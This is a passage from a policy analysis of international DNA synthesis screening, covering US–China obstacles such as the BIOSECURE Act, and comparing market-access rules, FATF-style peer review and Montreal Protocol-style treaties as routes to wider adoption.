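China's main contribution to standards of conduct for scientists is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a global network of science academies completed in 2021. The guidelines grew out of a proposal by China and Pakistan for a code of conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention. Under their ten principles, scientists should consider possible misuse at every stage of research, and institutions should train and supervise those scientists. The guidelines contain no procedure for screening DNA orders. American negotiators objected to the reference to them in the Geneva text,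 even though an American university had helped to write them. A proposal for matching screening rules could meet similar resistance if either government saw it as the other's project.

In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee published a revised AI safety framework that lists help with biological weapons among the risks. Chinese leaders have been less specific. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination on AI risks and praised existing cooperation on drugs and online fraud, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi also said the countries should "extend the list of cooperation and shorten the list of problems", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). DNA screening could be a fairly uncontroversial addition to the list of cooperation.

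Two experts whom Global Times interviewed emphasized carrying out what the presidents had agreed, and neither mentioned biology. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wanted working teams to put the leaders' understandings into practice. After the new rule on remote access to chips, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the United States first had to address the "negative factors" it had introduced.

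The Chinese science press has covered American screening policy without hostility. 王方's article on the November rule, in a newspaper of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presents it as a step forward with gaps and repeats Gronvall's complaint that it applies only inside the United States. The article quotes only American experts, so it gives little evidence of what Chinese scientists think. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese researchers have raised screening more often lately, and that Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS.

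Hopkins attributes the lack of a screening policy in China and India partly to weaker diplomatic contact with the United States. She says New Zealand acted despite its small market because its officials belonged to the same informal networks as American and British officials. The evidence is thin, since New Zealand's bill has stalled and Britain's guidance is voluntary, but it suggests that regular contact between officials could help even without a negotiated agreement.

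### What stands in the way

Each government suspects the other of hiding something dangerous. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming COVID-19 on a laboratory leak in Wuhan. Later that month, the Chinese government issued a paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared in the United States first. Hopkins notes that American intelligence assessments have described a biological weapons threat from China every year since 2022, while Beijing has repeatedly demanded answers about the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Hopkins adds that the discovery of an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas led to calls for tighter measures against Chinese providers in particular.

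AI could make these suspicions worse. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton applies the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another. American politicians and AI executives say AI could become enormously powerful and China must not catch up. Chinese leaders may conclude that the United States wants AI for hostile purposes, possibly including biological weapons. Paxton stresses that observers can learn almost nothing about an owner's intent from biological tools, so neither side can easily disprove the other's suspicions.

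DNA screening is aimed at criminals, terrorists and careless laboratories, which both governments have reason to fear. That makes it a safer subject for talks than each other's laboratories, provided that nobody presents it as a way to verify the biological weapons ban. It would not work for that, because a state weapons programme can make its own DNA.

American measures against Chinese biotechnology companies are a more practical obstacle. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) explains that the BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, will bar federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" or paying for their use through grants. The act can cover companies on a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies" or on a separate list that the White House budget office must publish by 18 December 2026. The bans should begin in mid to late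 2028, with exemptions for existing arrangements until about 2033.

This could undercut the American screening policy. Suppose that a Chinese DNA company meets every American condition and joins the health department's list of approved suppliers in 2027. It could still lose its federally funded customers a year later if it is on one of the BIOSECURE lists and the act's definition of services covers custom DNA. The example is plausible because the Pentagon put BGI's genomics company on its list in 2022. Good screening would not protect a company, since the Pentagon bases its listings on ties to the Chinese state and military. It listed WuXi AppTec, a large drug-research contractor, on those grounds in June 2026, then removed it in November to comply with a court order.

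The US Treasury proposed a further restriction on 22 October. According to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China's MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026), the rule would bar Americans from investing in, or forming joint ventures with, Chinese companies that work in many areas of biotechnology. It covers makers of equipment in an export-control category that includes the larger DNA synthesisers. An American company might be unable to form a joint venture with a Chinese manufacturer even if the purpose were to build screening into the manufacturer's machines. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December and may narrow the rule. China's commerce ministry has proposed its own restrictions on biotechnology deals.

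Supporters of these measures reasonably worry about dependence on Chinese manufacturers. In a 2024 survey cited by Legal 500, 79% of 124 American biopharmaceutical companies had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer. Such widespread dependence also means that American companies will keep using Chinese suppliers for years, so the United States has a continuing interest in how well those suppliers check their orders.

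Sharing information about suspicious customers would be harder than adopting similar rules. Hopkins warns that mistrust discourages it, and the law is also an obstacle. The American policy requires providers to report flagged orders to federal authorities, while China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. A Chinese provider that wanted American approval might therefore need Beijing's permission to comply. The two governments could start with more limited sharing. For example, two named offices could alert each other when a buyer has been refused a sequence of concern, without sending the rest of the customer's file.

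The dispute over chips affects efforts to match safeguards because Beijing sees the US chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. Washington issued its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce expires in January 2027. DNA screening makes sense by itself, but if Beijing offered it in exchange for chips, a breakdown in the chip talks could stop it.

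### What would show progress

| Step | Who would take it | When it could happen | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put DNA screening on the AI dialogue's agenda | Both | From the Miami summit in December 2026 | Interest, with no commitment |
| Name an office to exchange alerts about refused orders | Both | At any time | Willingness to share a little information |
| Require every provider in China to screen, including for exports | Beijing | No known timetable | A binding safeguard in the country with the most gene-length providers |
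| Extend screening to private buyers | Congress | 2027 at the earliest, if the current bills lapse | A safeguard for the American market beyond federal grants |
| Approve a Chinese supplier that meets the American conditions | US health department | Before October 2027 | Treatment based on screening rather than nationality |

The Chinese rule would be the most valuable of these. According to ChinaTalk, parts of the Biosecurity Law could already be read as calling for screening. If Chinese officials agree, they might be able to issue detailed requirements without a new law. The requirements would have to cover exports to help other countries much.

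The first decision to watch in Washington is which companies the budget office puts on its list. If the office lists major Chinese DNA companies regardless of how well they screen, those companies will have less reason to seek American approval in 2027.

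## Which route brings more countries in: market access, peer review or a treaty?

Market access can spread a rule without any agreement between governments. A Chinese DNA company that applies for American approval in 2027, for example, will do so to keep its customers, whatever Beijing decides about screening. Peer review puts pressure on governments directly, because officials from other countries inspect a state's laws and publish what they find. A treaty binds the states that join it and may limit their trade with those that don't.

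The routes differ in how many states they reach, how fast they work, whether anyone checks compliance, and whether the affected states accept them.

### Does a third of the market control half of the orders?

Hopkins and her co-author, Ishan Mehta, argue that foreign suppliers will screen in order to sell to Americans, who buy 30–40% of the synthetic DNA sold worldwide. They expect an American rule to affect more than those purchases, "plausibly mitigating risk from roughly half of global orders".

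Their article doesn't show how 30–40% becomes half. For that claim it cites a note in which Rocco Casagrande, the specialist who worked on IFP's model, estimates that federal money pays for 75% of American life-science research. That figure measures research funding, not orders outside the United States.

Half of all orders could still be screened if suppliers extend the American checks to customers elsewhere. Suppliers would have to screen a sixth of non-American orders if Americans place 40% of the total, or 29% if Americans place 30%. Both are plausible, since five international companies earn nearly half of gene synthesis revenue.

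But these calculations assume a rule for every American buyer, and the policy of November 2026 covers only buyers with federal funding. If federal money pays for 75% of American purchases, the policy directly covers 23–30% of the world's orders. The federal share is probably lower, because Hopkins and Mehta name pharmaceutical companies, which mostly spend their own money, among the main buyers. If the share is half, direct coverage falls to 15–20%, and suppliers would have to screen about 40% of all other orders to bring the total to half of the world's orders.

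A bigger problem with using this number to judge security is that the five large companies all belong to the industry consortium, so they already screen. Their orders count towards the half that an American rule would reach, but few of those orders would be newly screened. For these companies, the gain would come from NIST's tests, and it could be considerable given how badly consortium members did in the 1918 influenza test. The rule would put no pressure on a small supplier with no American customers, and a determined buyer is more likely to look for a supplier like that.

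### Could a supplier screen only its American sales?

It probably could. The gap that NTI found for private American customers would apply to most foreign ones too.

Hopkins and Mehta cite the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries. In Bradford's account, a company follows one market's rules everywhere when it can't easily run its business differently in each market. A carmaker, for instance, may prefer one engine design to two. DNA orders are much easier to separate by market, because each is its own job with its own sequence, customer and address.

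A company would probably run the software on every order, because that is simpler than sorting the orders first, but it could save staff time by checking customers thoroughly only when their funding requires it. It might then flag an order from a customer outside the United States and have no legal duty to find out who that customer is.

There is little evidence of what suppliers do in practice. IFP spoke to a German provider that bought a premium screening tool because its customers could only qualify for American grants if their supplier screened. The grant requirement has therefore influenced at least one foreign supplier, but it is unclear whether the company now uses the tool for all its customers. Eurofins Genomics, a large European supplier, published a notice called *US framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance*, which encourages customers to learn the requirements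 of the 2024 American rule. Eurofins was already in the consortium, so the notice is weak evidence that the rule led anyone to start screening. RAND's interviewees thought that American and British guidance had influenced multinational suppliers in Europe, but RAND describes the result as partial and uneven. According to 王方, Kevin Esvelt hopes that the new policy will lead companies to screen all their customers.

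The United States also weakens its own incentive for screening, because Chinese suppliers could lose their federally funded customers under the BIOSECURE Act however well they screen. K&L Gates' *BIOSECURE Act* (2026) suggests that the risk of designation under the act may also deter commercial partners.

### Would the European proposal reach further?

The European Commission's proposal covers privately funded buyers, but the EU market is smaller. RAND estimates it at $800 million to $1.1 billion and the world market in the low single-digit billions. If the world total is $4 billion, the EU accounts for 20–27% of purchases. Suppliers would then have to screen about a third of orders from outside the EU for the rule to reach half the world market.

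A foreign company could separate its European orders as easily as its American ones, but a European company might not be able to. The proposal, as Hopkins and Mehta summarise it, covers businesses that make DNA in the EU as well as those that sell it there. If that provision survives the negotiations, companies would also have to screen exports from European factories, which a pure market-access rule can't require.

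Checking compliance is harder outside the EU. Member states would audit providers, but their inspectors have no right to enter a laboratory in Shenzhen. The EU could bar a company that refuses an audit, but the ban would work only if customs officers or buyers noticed that the company was still shipping to the EU.

If Congress extended the American duty to private buyers and the EU adopted its proposal, the two rules would together directly cover about 55–62% of purchases, assuming the US accounts for 35%. This estimate doesn't rely on companies screening anyone else, but it combines figures from different market-research firms, which may define the market differently. Still, adding a second large market is a more certain way to increase coverage than relying on suppliers to screen their other customers.

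### How the Financial Action Task Force works

Neither rule would oblige any other government to pass a law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has persuaded many governments to do so without a treaty. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 recommendations, which include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The FATF has a staff of 65, according to a book review in Lawfare.

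FATF and its regional partner bodies check compliance through mutual evaluations. Experts from other countries study a country's laws, visit for about two weeks and question officials and banks. They then rate separately whether the laws match the recommendations and whether the system works in practice. Member governments debate the draft before publication, and a country with poor ratings must report on its progress.

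FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists, which it updates three times a year. The "grey list" covers countries that have promised to fix the problems under closer monitoring. The "blacklist" covers those that aren't cooperating, and FATF asks all other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries and the blacklist had two, Iran and North Korea.

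### Does listing a country hurt it?

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, examined quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. Their main estimates cover 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Investors may already have other reasons to leave a country when it joins the list, so the researchers assembled 2,842 possible control variables, from exchange rates to American interest rates. A machine-learning method selected those that best predicted capital flows and those that best predicted listing, and an ordinary regression then used both sets.

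Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows, such as bank loans, each fell by about 3% to 3.6%. The estimated total reduction was 4.8% when the listing period included one quarter on either side of the announcement, and 8.2% when it included four. Inflows tended to recover after the initial drop. Only about 0.7% of the observations involve grey-listing, so a few unusual countries could strongly affect the estimate.

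A later study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a much smaller fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points when it compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions. That comparison should separate the effect of the announcement from slower economic trouble. I would give more weight to these figures than to the IMF paper's, though even they are a substantial loss for a poor country.

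Political scientist Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) concludes that the lists significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. She argues that banks treat the list as a warning and move money elsewhere, and governments change the law to get it back. According to Kida and Paetzold's summary, her evidence on bank flows covers 39 countries from 2010 to 2015, ten of them listed, and shows a 15–16% fall in inflows.

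That second link is disputed. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, found that the effect on bank flows disappears when the analysis includes the full set of countries. This doesn't contradict the finding about laws, because governments may respond to a loss they only expect. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes businesses and campaigners using the threat of economic harm to press governments for reform, and governments using it to overcome opposition to new laws.

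### Laws on paper

Governments' record of enforcing those laws is less encouraging. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to criminalize money laundering. Yet leaked documents showed that bankers at HSBC's Swiss arm helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers revealed that banks and law firms around the world routinely broke the rules. In field experiments, banks often failed to check risky customers properly, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst.

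Customer checks are also the weakest part of DNA screening, so a peer review for DNA would face the same problem. FATF uses its second set of ratings to try to address it. For DNA, assessors could test screening more directly by placing blinded test orders with a sample of a country's providers.

If reviewers published a list of countries that failed the tests, dangerous buyers could use it to decide where to buy, a problem that is less acute for banks. A list of countries without a screening law would reveal little, since laws are already public. Reviewers could therefore publish their legal findings and send the test results only to the government concerned, but outsiders would then see only the compliance on paper that critics of FATF complain about.

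It isn't clear who would act on a list either. Almost every country needs foreign banks, which have to judge the risk of dealing with it, but a country with no DNA industry has nothing comparable to lose. India or China might lose sales if foreign buyers began to avoid their suppliers, but that pressure would again come from market access.

FATF has also caused resentment. None of the 19 countries on its February 2021 grey list was a full member, although it later listed two full members, Turkey and South Africa. Officials from small countries can reasonably ask why banks in rich countries do so badly in experiments. Governments that already see the Australia Group as a rich countries' club would probably see a DNA list the same way.

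### What made the Montreal Protocol universal

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member has joined it. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force in 1989, and later had to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members could avoid these trade restrictions by showing that they were following the same phase-out.

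The threat became stronger as more countries joined, since outsiders had fewer places to trade. The protocol could not take effect until at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first members knew the group would be big enough to matter.

An extra ten years to comply and a fund for additional costs, agreed in 1990, also helped bring in developing countries. China and India joined only after governments agreed on the fund, so the trade limits were not the only reason countries joined. The protocol also lets a two-thirds majority speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical when consensus fails, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. A screening treaty would need a similar procedure for updating its sequence lists, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no such procedure.

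Like CFC production, DNA synthesis is concentrated in a few places, which helps, but most of the other conditions are missing.

A customs laboratory can test a cylinder for CFCs, but a tube of screened DNA is identical to a tube of unscreened DNA. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem when they considered banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They decided in 1993 that such a ban wasn't feasible. An import ban on unscreened DNA would likewise depend on the supplier's records.

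The penalty would also fall on the wrong people. Most countries without a screening rule export little or no DNA, so a ban on imports from them would cost them almost nothing. Only a ban on exports to them would hurt, but it would stop the Kenyan researcher from buying her jellyfish gene and strongly support developing countries' complaints about controls on biological goods.

Two other conditions are missing. A worldwide phase-out promised chemical companies a new market for their substitutes, but screening adds to a DNA company's expenses without giving it a new product to sell. There is also no fund to cover poorer countries' costs.

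### The routes compared

| | Reach | Speed | Who checks | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American purchasing rule | Suppliers that want federally funded customers | Full force in October 2027 | NIST tests suppliers and their screening systems | Suppliers choose to join, and their governments have no say |
| EU proposal | All suppliers to the EU market | Adoption expected in 2027, with duties to follow | Member states audit providers | EU governments vote on it, and others have no say |
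| Peer review, as in FATF | More than 200 jurisdictions | About ten years for a full round of evaluations | Visiting experts from other countries | Resentment among countries outside the core group |
| Treaty with trade limits, as in the Montreal Protocol | Every UN member | Signed in 1987, universal by 2009 | Members report their own data, and a committee reviews failures | High, with money and extra time for poorer countries |

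For DNA companies, market access is the fastest route. It could put suppliers in a dozen countries through NIST's tests before any of their governments had drafted a law. But having its name on an American list would not make a supplier's home country a participant. Other companies there could carry on as before, and nobody there would be responsible for receiving reports or investigating refused buyers. Peer review has the best record of getting laws passed without a treaty, and the ozone treaty reached the most states, but both depended on penalties, and governments have not found one for DNA.

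### Combining the routes

Hopkins and Mehta would use American purchasing rules to set the minimum requirements, the ISO standard to provide common technical terms, and trade agreements to let countries recognise one another's certificates. NIST chairs the American advisory group to the relevant ISO committee, so it could bring the purchasing rules and the standard closer together. The United States would also notify the World Trade Organization of its rules, which lets other members comment and makes a later complaint about hidden protectionism harder to sustain.

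The main weakness is that neither of the proposed negotiating forums, a US–EU council and an Indo-Pacific economic group, includes China, the country with the most makers of gene-length DNA. Both forums date from the Biden administration. Mutual recognition between Washington and Brussels would save large companies some paperwork, but it would require a certificate for the whole screening process, and no such certificate exists yet.

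Several governments could also form a purchasing club. They would agree on a minimum standard, have independent auditors certify the suppliers that meet it, and require anyone spending public research money to buy from those suppliers. The club would not need every country's consent, and each new member would make the certificate more valuable, much as each new member of the Montreal Protocol made staying outside more expensive. A supplier in a country with no screening law could still qualify.

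IFP's warning about public lists is the most serious objection to a purchasing club, because buyers need to know which suppliers are certified. American policy already carries this risk, since it has its own list of approved suppliers. A club could let only registered institutions look up a supplier, but thousands of laboratories would still have access. IFP prefers national mandates because any provider in a country with a mandate might be screening orders. On that view, a purchasing club is useful mainly as a step towards mandates and could do harm if governments stopped there.

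Hopkins and Mehta would also use tax incentives and export finance to help American screening companies sell their services abroad. Small suppliers could then buy a tested system instead of building one. But nearly all the independent screening companies are American, so a foreign DNA company might have to trust one of them with its customers' designs. Software that hides the sequence during the check would reduce that worry. The security rule would still seem to create customers for American industry, and Beijing in particular would be quick to point that out.

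Peer review could also be tied to purchasing rules. Suppliers from countries that passed a review would get faster approval in the big markets, and a fund would help poorer governments prepare. Of these combinations, this one gives a government the clearest reason to act, since a good review would help all its exporters. But it would penalize a careful company for its government's failings, as the American rule on foreign laboratory oversight does. Letting such a company apply on its own would be fairer, but each company that did so would reduce its government's incentive to seek a review.
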